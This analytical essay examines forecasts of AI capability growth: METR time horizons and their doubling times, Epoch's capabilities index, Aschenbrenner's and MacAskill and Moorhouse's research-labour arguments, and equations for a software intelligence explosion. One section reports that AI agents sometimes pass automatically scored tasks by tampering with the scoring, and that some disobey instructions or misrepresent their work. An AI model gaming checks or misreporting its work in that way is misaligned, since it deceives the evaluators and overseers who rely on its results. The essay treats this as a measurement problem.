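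Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a much-repeated forecast of this kind in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They say that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and that extending this trend would bring tasks of "several months" of expert time within reach by mid-2028. At that rate, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow to about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of work, by mid-2028. Reaching three months of work, or 500 hours, would only require doubling every 5.2 months. The forecast would therefore hold even if growth slowed considerably, but not if it returned to the old seven-month doubling time, which would give a horizon of only a little over one month of work.

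Their figures would fit together better if they meant a higher success rate. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same for Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would be a little over two hours. If that doubled every three months, it would reach about 1,400 hours by June 2028, or about eight months of work.

The forecasts from the three doubling times should already differ. By November 2026 they imply horizons of about 29 hours (seven months), 57 hours (four months) and 100 hours (89 days), all beyond the range in which METR considered its older task set reliable. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means at 50% success, his estimate is closest to the seven-month forecast. But it is converted from scores on other tests, so it can't establish which rate is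 right.

### Which part of the past to extend

Epoch's Capabilities Index offers a partial check. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies about 8 points a year earlier. The pace since then has been fairly steady. Epoch's later estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, as iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. (Anthropic's own index has sped up more recently, to 1.9 times its earlier pace since October 2025, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)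 examines.)

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, passes on a rule of thumb for converting the index to time horizons. Among the models METR has tested, about five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 8 points a year means a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 to 16 points a year means one about every four months. The rule comes partly from the same models, so some agreement between the index and METR's doubling times was to be expected. Still, the index supports a single speedup in 2024 followed by steady growth. It gives little support to forecasts that doubling times, having fallen from seven months to four, will keep shrinking.

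*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) raises a different doubt about 2024. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires far more improvement.

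The leading models crossed that easy stretch between early 2024 and early 2025, so any rate fitted from 2024 includes some cheap doublings. This counts against the 89-day figure in particular. It can't explain the whole speed-up, because growth stayed fast afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour to Opus 4.6 at twelve, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, and both models are beyond the flat stretch. (With Anthropic's older figure of an hour and a half for the first model, the doubling time is four months.)

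Whether the newer pace lasts depends on what caused it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers could increase the compute used for it very quickly while it was a small share of their total, but once it takes up a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this explains the faster pace, progress since 2024 includes a one-off gain, and the pace should slow somewhat even if total compute keeps growing as before.

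If compute itself grows more slowly, the effect could be much larger. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, an analysis connected with METR, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker observe that compute and the time horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, which improve through research that also uses compute. Slower compute growth therefore eventually slows algorithmic progress too, and the growth rate of the horizon ends up proportional to that of compute. If compute growth had halved in February 2026 and the effect were immediate, a four-month doubling time would become eight months. A 12-hour horizon would then grow to about 136 hours by June 2028, less than the seven-month trend gives.

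Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% success would arrive seven years later than a straight extrapolation suggests. This delay depends on one company's spending plans and on the assumption that AI researchers cannot make up for the missing compute. The model rules out an explosion driven by software alone by assumption, so its result is not evidence against one. A slowdown may be unlikely in the near term, since METR saw no sign of major limits on algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months when it examined Anthropic. However, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR had little confidence in this conclusion.

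For a forecast of a year or so, a doubling time near four months has the best support. It matches the recent horizons and the steady rise of Epoch's index, and it doesn't depend on the easy stretch that Fithian found. For a forecast to June 2028, the seven-month rate is a serious possibility again, because compute growth could slow by then. The 89-day rate looks the weakest of the four as a plain extrapolation. A forecaster who expects growth that fast needs another reason, such as AI doing more of the research.

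### Success rates, long tasks and cheating

The choice of success rate affects when a forecast comes true more than how steep it is. A common objection to using 50% is that nobody would rely on a worker who fails half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about five and a half times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. If that ratio holds for later models, the 80% horizon will follow the same trend about ten months later, assuming a doubling time of four months. The institute's estimate that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months suggests that it has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon on METR's tasks.

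The delay grows quickly for anyone who needs more reliability than that. On GPT-5's fitted curve, 99% success corresponds to tasks of about half a minute. That figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but it explains why a model with a horizon of hours can be frustrating on ten-minute jobs. If someone can easily check the work and run the model again, 50% reliability may be enough.

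Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact, even if only one or two people did the task, and it uses an estimate if nobody succeeded. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the task lengths by the same factor does not change how fast the horizons grow.

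If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the horizons of recent models are too low compared with those of older ones. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Chan and colleagues list cheating, disobeying instructions and misrepresenting work among the weaknesses of current systems. When a program scores a task automatically, an agent can sometimes pass by tampering with the scoring instead of solving the problem. Counting such runs as successes makes the horizon too long, but counting them as failures can make it too short, since the agent might have completed the task without cheating. Excluding them leaves even fewer results on the longest tasks. If cheating becomes more common as models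 improve, how evaluators count it will affect the horizon's measured growth rate as well as its level.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR used only tasks that a computer could mark, but work in an office or laboratory is often less clear-cut. METR acknowledged in its original post that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. All the original tasks were in software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether similar trends held in other areas, including self-driving and agents that operate a computer, using data that was often less robust.

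Naam compares the graph with work inside AI companies, using figures published by OpenAI and Google on how often agents complete real research tasks. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The time horizons predicted from Epoch's index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

Some of that gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam accepts that an expert in the area might be as much as ten times faster. A two-hour METR task could take 12 minutes for someone who works on that code every day. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, real-world horizons would be three or four times shorter than predicted, though at a four-month doubling time that difference amounts to less than a year of progress. Naam's more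 damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains figures that partly support his view. From March to October, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A rough calculation with METR's type of curve puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend. In the same calculation, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16 or 17.

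Two bands of task lengths are limited evidence for a curve, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. But if the pattern is real, agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. The delay between the 50% and 80% horizons would then keep growing, so a forecast of reliable work could not simply use the slope of the 50% line.

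METR's November update tests the same worry with tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored and considered useless. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A program can't check the answers to these tasks, so reinforcement learning is harder to apply to them. The same is true of choosing a research direction, which an AI system would have to do to run AI research by itself.

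### What a height on the graph means

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make little use of trend lines. In the book's online supplement, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line which has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that people want to know what will happen when the line reaches a certain height, which the trend doesn't show. Their example is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A forecaster can project perplexity quite accurately and still have no idea which value goes with good chess, let alone with the ability to kill everyone.

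The time horizon escapes part of this criticism because its units mean something outside the test. A reader can picture a week's work, but not a fall in perplexity. Yet equal steps on the graph need not be equal steps in ability. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount hotter. Without such a scale, he says, there is no basis for claiming either that capability itself is improving exponentially or that it is hitting a wall. Fithian's flat stretch is an example from METR's own data. If a similar stretch exists between a week and a year, a small improvement in ability could take models across it, but if the scale is instead unusually steep there, years of steady progress might not be enough.

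The objection limits reassuring forecasts as much as alarming ones. Someone who projects a one-month horizon for 2028 has not shown that such a system would be manageable, and someone who projects four years has not shown that it could run a laboratory. Chan and colleagues come closest to explaining what a given horizon would mean when they say that many AI research projects take several months. The 50% line measures the ability to complete such a project when somebody else has specified it and success can be tested automatically. Deciding whether the project is worth doing is a different ability, and a model could reach a nine-month horizon without it.

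## The argument that steady growth is already enough

Time horizons describe what one model can do. Another kind of extrapolation uses growth in the resources behind the models, such as chips and better algorithms, to estimate how much research all the world's AI systems could do together. Its defenders claim that the outcome would be extreme even if growth didn't speed up. They argue that if these resources kept growing at recent rates, or even much more slowly, AI would before long supply far more research labour than people do.

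### Straight lines on a graph

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, made this style of forecasting popular. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". He called such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until that April, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

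He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Algorithmic efficiency had been improving at a similar pace, so each year the same result took about a third of the compute. Multiplied together, the two gains made what he called "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling," his term for changes that let a trained model use more of the ability it already has, such as giving it tools or letting it reason step by step. He did not put a yearly rate on those gains.

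Aschenbrenner translated effective compute into ability by comparing models with schoolchildren. He likened GPT-2, from 2019, to roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student, with 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute between them. He expected about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and therefore another jump in ability of the same size. Five is a little generous by his own figures. One order of magnitude a year for four years gives four, and he reached five only by assuming growth in compute that he thought plausible, rather than the smaller growth he thought very likely.

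Aschenbrenner didn't expect these trends to hold for long. A company can go from spending a million dollars on a model to spending a hundred billion only once, and after that its budget can't grow much faster than the economy. Chips can be specialised for AI only once too, and most of the talented people who might work on algorithms will already be doing so. He expected growth of about ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s and a "slow slog" after the early 2030s. His forecast therefore depends on AGI being reachable during this one period of unusually fast growth, and he thought that if it had not arrived within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

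The later part of the essay no longer relies on trend continuation. Aschenbrenner assumed that once AI could do the research, companies would run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, soon at much faster than human speed. These would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He considered it conservative to expect only a tenfold speed-up from a million times more research effort, because he had already allowed for a shortage of compute for experiments.

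Aschenbrenner credited the best objection to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but a much smaller number of people at AI companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. If extra researchers matter so much, the academics should be contributing more, and Bradbury argued that they don't because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that few of the academics were working on language models, that they didn't know what the companies knew, and that automated researchers would be far better than the academics. These replies weaken the comparison, but they aren't evidence that a larger workforce with the same compute would make much faster progress.

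He forecast AI engineers with blind spots in 2026 or 2027, automation of over 90% of research a year later, and progress at ten times the old pace in 2028 or 2029. Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe something close to the first stage. AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. The early part of a forecast like this can come true without the later part, because the early part relied on trends and the later part on a guess about what automated researchers could do.

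### Research labour that grows 25-fold a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely much less on automated researchers improving AI itself. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse work at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress. They start with four growth rates:

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold |
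| Algorithmic efficiency in training | 3-fold |
| Efficiency of running a model of given ability | 10-fold |
| Compute available for running models | 2.5-fold |

The training figures imply that effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year. But how many AI researchers could run at once depends on the lower two rows. If a model of fixed ability needs a tenth as much compute to run, and companies have two and a half times as many chips, they can run 25 times as many copies.

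MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. They argue that this effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once AI can do research as well as people. Growth could be faster if companies spent some of the gains on smarter models instead of more copies, which they would do only if it produced more research. The figure also excludes improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic informally estimated at another threefold a year.

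Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI effort as growing 600 times faster, which is 2,400% annual growth divided by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort would double about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years.

The tenfold yearly fall in running costs is the least secure of the four rates. The evidence for it is mainly prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write. By early 2025, a better model cost about 4 cents. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect slower gains in one of their notes. If developers make a model cheaper by shrinking it and training it for longer, halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Tenfold yearly growth in effective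 training compute would then make models only about three times cheaper to run each year, and the number of copies would grow eightfold instead of 25-fold, which is still far faster than human research grows.

Their argument turns on the moment of parity, when AI contributes as much research as all human researchers do. Suppose human effort today is 1 and AI effort is a hundredth of that, with both growing at the rates above:

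| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of the total over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 6.25 | 7.33 | about 470% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 156 | 157 | about 2,050% |

Human effort and AI effort each grow at a constant rate here, yet the total accelerates sharply without any feedback loop, because AI effort starts small but grows much faster and overtakes human effort. Someone who tracked only the total would see 5% growth in year 0, hardly more than the human rate, and might reasonably forecast that growth would stay near 5%.

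### A century of progress in ten years

More research effort does not bring proportionally more discoveries, and MacAskill and Moorhouse build this into their estimate. They use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

*S* is total research effort, *A* is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so 100 times as many researchers make research only about 30 times faster. Dividing by a power of *A* accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

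If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology in this equation eventually grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. A century at that rate makes technology about 3.5 times as productive. To fit that century of progress into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast, which requires two increases in research effort. An immediate 21.5-fold increase would raise the pace tenfold, since 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to hold that pace as ideas became harder to find, which is another 29-fold increase over ten years. Together, the two increases would multiply research effort by about 620. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year.

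MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much AI research effort might grow in the ten years after parity. Their lower scenario looks like this:

| Input | Growth per year | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none | none |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold | 1,000-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |

(Their text once gives ten billion-fold for what appears to be the same scenario, but the rows multiply to ten million.) They calculate that this growth in effort would make technology about 50 times as productive in ten years, equivalent to more than three centuries of progress at the current rate. Diminishing returns in the equation are so severe that a 10 million-fold increase in effort raises productivity only about 50-fold, so the conclusion holds only because effort grows so much.

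The "conservative" scenario holds less constant than its name suggests. It freezes the size of training runs and rules out any acceleration from AI improving its own algorithms. But algorithms still improve nearly as fast as before, whereas in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, they improve more slowly once compute growth slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse also attribute the end of growth in training to a power shortage, yet they allow the compute for running AI, which also needs power, to grow a thousandfold. Companies can spread that work over many sites, and chips will use less energy, but a thousandfold increase would still be hard to achieve during a power shortage.

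Even so, the simple version of the argument would hold even if its estimates were well off. The equation requires research effort to increase about 600-fold, and better algorithms alone would increase it 10,000-fold, while extra compute alone would increase it 1,000-fold. The argument would fail if compute stopped growing and efficiency gains reduced the compute needed to run models only by the square-root rule, because research effort would then increase only 100-fold.

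MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a claim that sounds stronger: total research would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, six times the human rate. The claim is true, but 24% is well short of the yearly doubling needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. By their equation, ten years of such growth after parity would bring perhaps two or three decades of progress. That would be remarkable by historical standards, but it is a much milder forecast than the one people usually attach to the claim.

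A century of progress in a decade would be hard to live through, even if every discovery were welcome, because people and institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

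### Twenty million researchers at one company

Chan and colleagues make a related calculation for a single AI company. They ask how large its research workforce would be if its models were as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as models do today:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

The top figure is their estimate of how much text OpenAI could generate each day with all the compute it has for running models. The figure for tokens per researcher-day comes from AI research tasks on which models wrote an average of half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The result is a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, in companies that now employ thousands.

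Chan and colleagues allow for their estimate of tokens per day of work being off by about a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Aschenbrenner's estimate is near the top of that range mostly because of how he measured a day's work. He assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in eight hours, which is a tenth of the tokens the models used. He predicted about 24 trillion tokens a day for 2027, the same order of magnitude as the capacity Chan and colleagues attribute to OpenAI in 2026.

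The half-million tokens measure how much a model writes in a working day's attempt at research, which isn't the same as a day of expert work. A system good enough to replace an expert might do so by thinking for much longer, and the more tokens it needs, the smaller the workforce. Giving all 10^13 tokens to research would also leave nothing for paying customers, but this matters less than it might seem, because a tenth of that capacity would still provide the equivalent of 2 million researchers by the central estimate. The company may not be able to usefully employ so many researchers, since they would have to share its compute for experiments. If it has 5,000 human researchers today, 20 million automated ones would each have 1/4,000 as much.

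Chan and colleagues say the AI workforce would also expand 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency gains. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They base the AI estimate on a study of prices, which found that the cost of running a model of a given ability fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At those rates, a 100-fold expansion takes between eight months and two years. It would take longer with the same chips, because part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper hardware.

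The seven-decade figure is harder to reconcile with another reading of the same evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues, but MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the same source for an increase in research effort of only about 20-fold since 1930. The two may be using different measures. In any case, slower growth in human research effort would make the contrast larger. At 4% a year, human research effort would take nearly 120 years to grow 100-fold.

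### When parity would come

All of these calculations begin at parity, when AI can do research as well as people. Growth rates in resources can't show how much is needed to reach that point. Before then, the 25-fold growth only increases the number of systems that can't yet do research as well as people. For example, the price of GPT-3.5's abilities has fallen so far that someone could now run 500 times as many models of that quality for the same money, but GPT-3.5 could not do research by itself, and 500 copies can't either.

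MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons for expecting parity. The first is that models had caught up with human experts on some tests, including doctoral-level science questions and competitive programming. The second is much like Aschenbrenner's argument. Effective training compute grew about a millionfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and at the rates of early 2025 it would grow that much again in just over four years. They judged that one more increase of that size, or perhaps two, was fairly likely to produce models better than the best human researchers. They thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one.

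This is a judgement about ability, and the input trends can't show whether it is right. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to trend lines also applies to this judgement. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that research involves choosing directions, coordinating with other teams and waiting days for results, none of which the tests capture well.

Defenders of the argument can reply that companies have strong reasons to spend heavily on whatever still prevents their models from working alone, and that AI able to carry out long projects could work on that problem too. More capable models might also pick up research judgement as a by-product of learning to complete longer tasks. These are good reasons to expect parity eventually, but they are much less help in predicting when. The timing matters because training compute can't keep growing at its recent rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect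 the largest training runs to hit power and other limits after growing roughly another 10,000-fold, probably within a decade. If parity needs more than that, better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

Uncertainty about parity also affects how to interpret the numbers afterwards. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move with advice from four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to show that greater ability can be worth an enormous number of extra people. The game is also a reason not to count researchers as though they were interchangeable. Chan and colleagues suspect that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. Twenty million systems that match experts at most of the job but are poor at choosing problems might do far less than their number suggests.

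### How much extra thinking is worth

The equation behind the century in a decade comes from a world in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues warn that such equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, since some problems have to be solved in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse try out a different assumption in a footnote, prompted by the economist Phil Trammell. Extra researchers first take on the work that is easiest to divide up, so each multiplication of the workforce adds the same fixed amount to the pace of progress:

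growth rate of technology = θ × ln(*S*)

Here θ is a constant, and MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of *S* so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect today as in the main equation. A ten million-fold increase then raises the growth rate of technology from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast. If effort grew fivefold a year for a decade to reach that point, the decade would bring about 70 years of progress at today's pace. The figure would be lower if it accounted for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this equation the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear".

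This footnote is a more serious challenge to the argument than any doubt about its growth rates. The two equations agree about the effect of small increases but differ about increases far larger than any in the historical record, so past data can't settle which is closer to the truth. The main text's large margins protect the argument against slower growth in AI, but they offer little protection if each further tenfold increase in researchers adds less than the one before.

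Experiments raise a similar problem. In another version of their calculation, MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 70% in research, and physical work and equipment a weight of 30%. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold instead of 620-fold. They round this up to 10,000-fold, and their lower scenario still exceeds it by a factor of a thousand. But this version assumes that extra thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. If nobody will trust a drug without a three-year trial, a thousand times more thought beforehand does not shorten the trial.

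MacAskill and Moorhouse reply first that progress is an average across fields. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could advance far enough to bring the average up. This reply depends on their broad definition of technological progress, which includes all scientific and intellectual advances. A century of mathematics in a decade would be extraordinary, but it would feel very different from a decade that brought the equivalents of penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power.

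Their other replies address the shortage of experiments more directly. With thinking so abundant, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing one experiment and analysing its results. They could also reanalyse existing data and replace some physical tests with simulations. High returns would attract investment in laboratories, and people displaced from desk research could run the equipment until robots took over. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about AI research. He reports that colleagues at AI companies agree that avoiding bugs and badly chosen experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. All this could ease the shortage considerably, but a three-to-tenfold saving is small compared with a ten-million-fold increase in thinking, and much of it could be made only once.

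Factories also take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse say power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years, and their fastest example, Tesla's Shanghai plant, took ten months. They imagine fully automated factories that can build copies of themselves in two years, with three quarters of the factories doing so. The stock of factories would then double every two and a half years, growing about 16-fold in a decade. No industrial economy has come close to sustaining such growth, but a 16-fold increase is still tiny compared with a ten million-fold increase in research effort. Even on these assumptions, the world would accumulate designs far faster than it could build them, and people would need more time to adopt what was built.

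## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that AI research effort would grow at a constant rate and asked how that would affect technology in general. They mostly left aside the feedback loop in which an automated workforce keeps improving AI itself. With this loop, progress would speed up if the workforce grew faster than the problems got harder, and slow down otherwise.

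Most work on this question assumes a fixed stock of chips. New chips need factories, which take years to build, whereas a better AI system can start doing research almost as soon as it exists. A feedback loop that runs through software alone would therefore be the fastest kind.

### The equation

Chan and colleagues write the model like this:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra speed extra labour buys. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate halves each time software quality doubles. (MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation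 for technology in general has the same form, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4.)

Full automation ties *E* to *A*. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1. At exactly 1 progress stays exponential, and below 1 it slows down. In words, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles.

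Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the power of *A* in the combined equation before the division. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but their values usually differ otherwise. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half for the second. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead,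 they last 2 months, 1.5 and about 1.1, and mathematically the software's efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but *r* is about 0.6 in the first and about 1.7 in the second.

The model is most defensible when *A* measures how efficiently a given AI system runs, because greater efficiency allows more copies to run. Software progress also makes systems more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that these capability gains increase the effective number of researchers in the same proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

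### What past research suggests about r

When software and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is software's growth rate divided by that of research effort. People can therefore estimate *r* from years in which humans did the research. For instance, algorithms of all kinds have improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates has grown by about 7% a year. That makes *r* about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with especially great caution.

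They also collect more careful estimates by Epoch AI for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of the five, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust this range by judgement. Including gains from better ways of using a trained model, as well as from better training, might double *r*. Including new abilities, which the figures also omit, might double it again. These adjustments give a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because the past gains came while computing power was growing, whereas their scenario holds it constant. Adjustments this large can move *r* across the threshold.

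Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, therefore put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. They think hardware loops are stronger, and give a 65% chance to a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% to one in which AI and robots also build them. The values of *r* for separate loops add up, so a software loop at 0.7 and a chip loop at 0.5 would accelerate together although neither would alone. With all three loops running, their estimate rises to 90%. They stress that these are rough guesses. Each cycle of the hardware loops would also take much longer than a cycle of the software loop.

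Chan and colleagues rely on newer figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers three subfields of AI research. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. If neighbouring fields contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Growth in compute is more likely to have pushed them upwards. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Without ever larger runs, researchers might have found fewer useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this problem,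 in which better algorithms stop raising capability once they catch up with the compute available for training.

### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues give an example of how quickly progress could accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, about as long as software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

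Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes 76% as long, so the doublings last 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. Reaching ten times the original growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and the software would be more than 350 times as good as at the start. The same equation reaches infinity two months later, so the example ends close to the point where the model has to fail.

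The strangest part of the calculation is the λ of 1.40, which implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. Ord assumes that λ cannot exceed 1, because people duplicate one another's work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes the same assumption. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, the acceleration would disappear. Lowering λ alone is probably too large a correction, though, because steady past growth constrains the ratio of the two exponents more tightly than it constrains either one. Lowering both so that *r* stays at 1.39 makes the tenfold speed-up take about 23 months instead of 17.

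The starting pace matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles every seven and a half months. Starting from that pace, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

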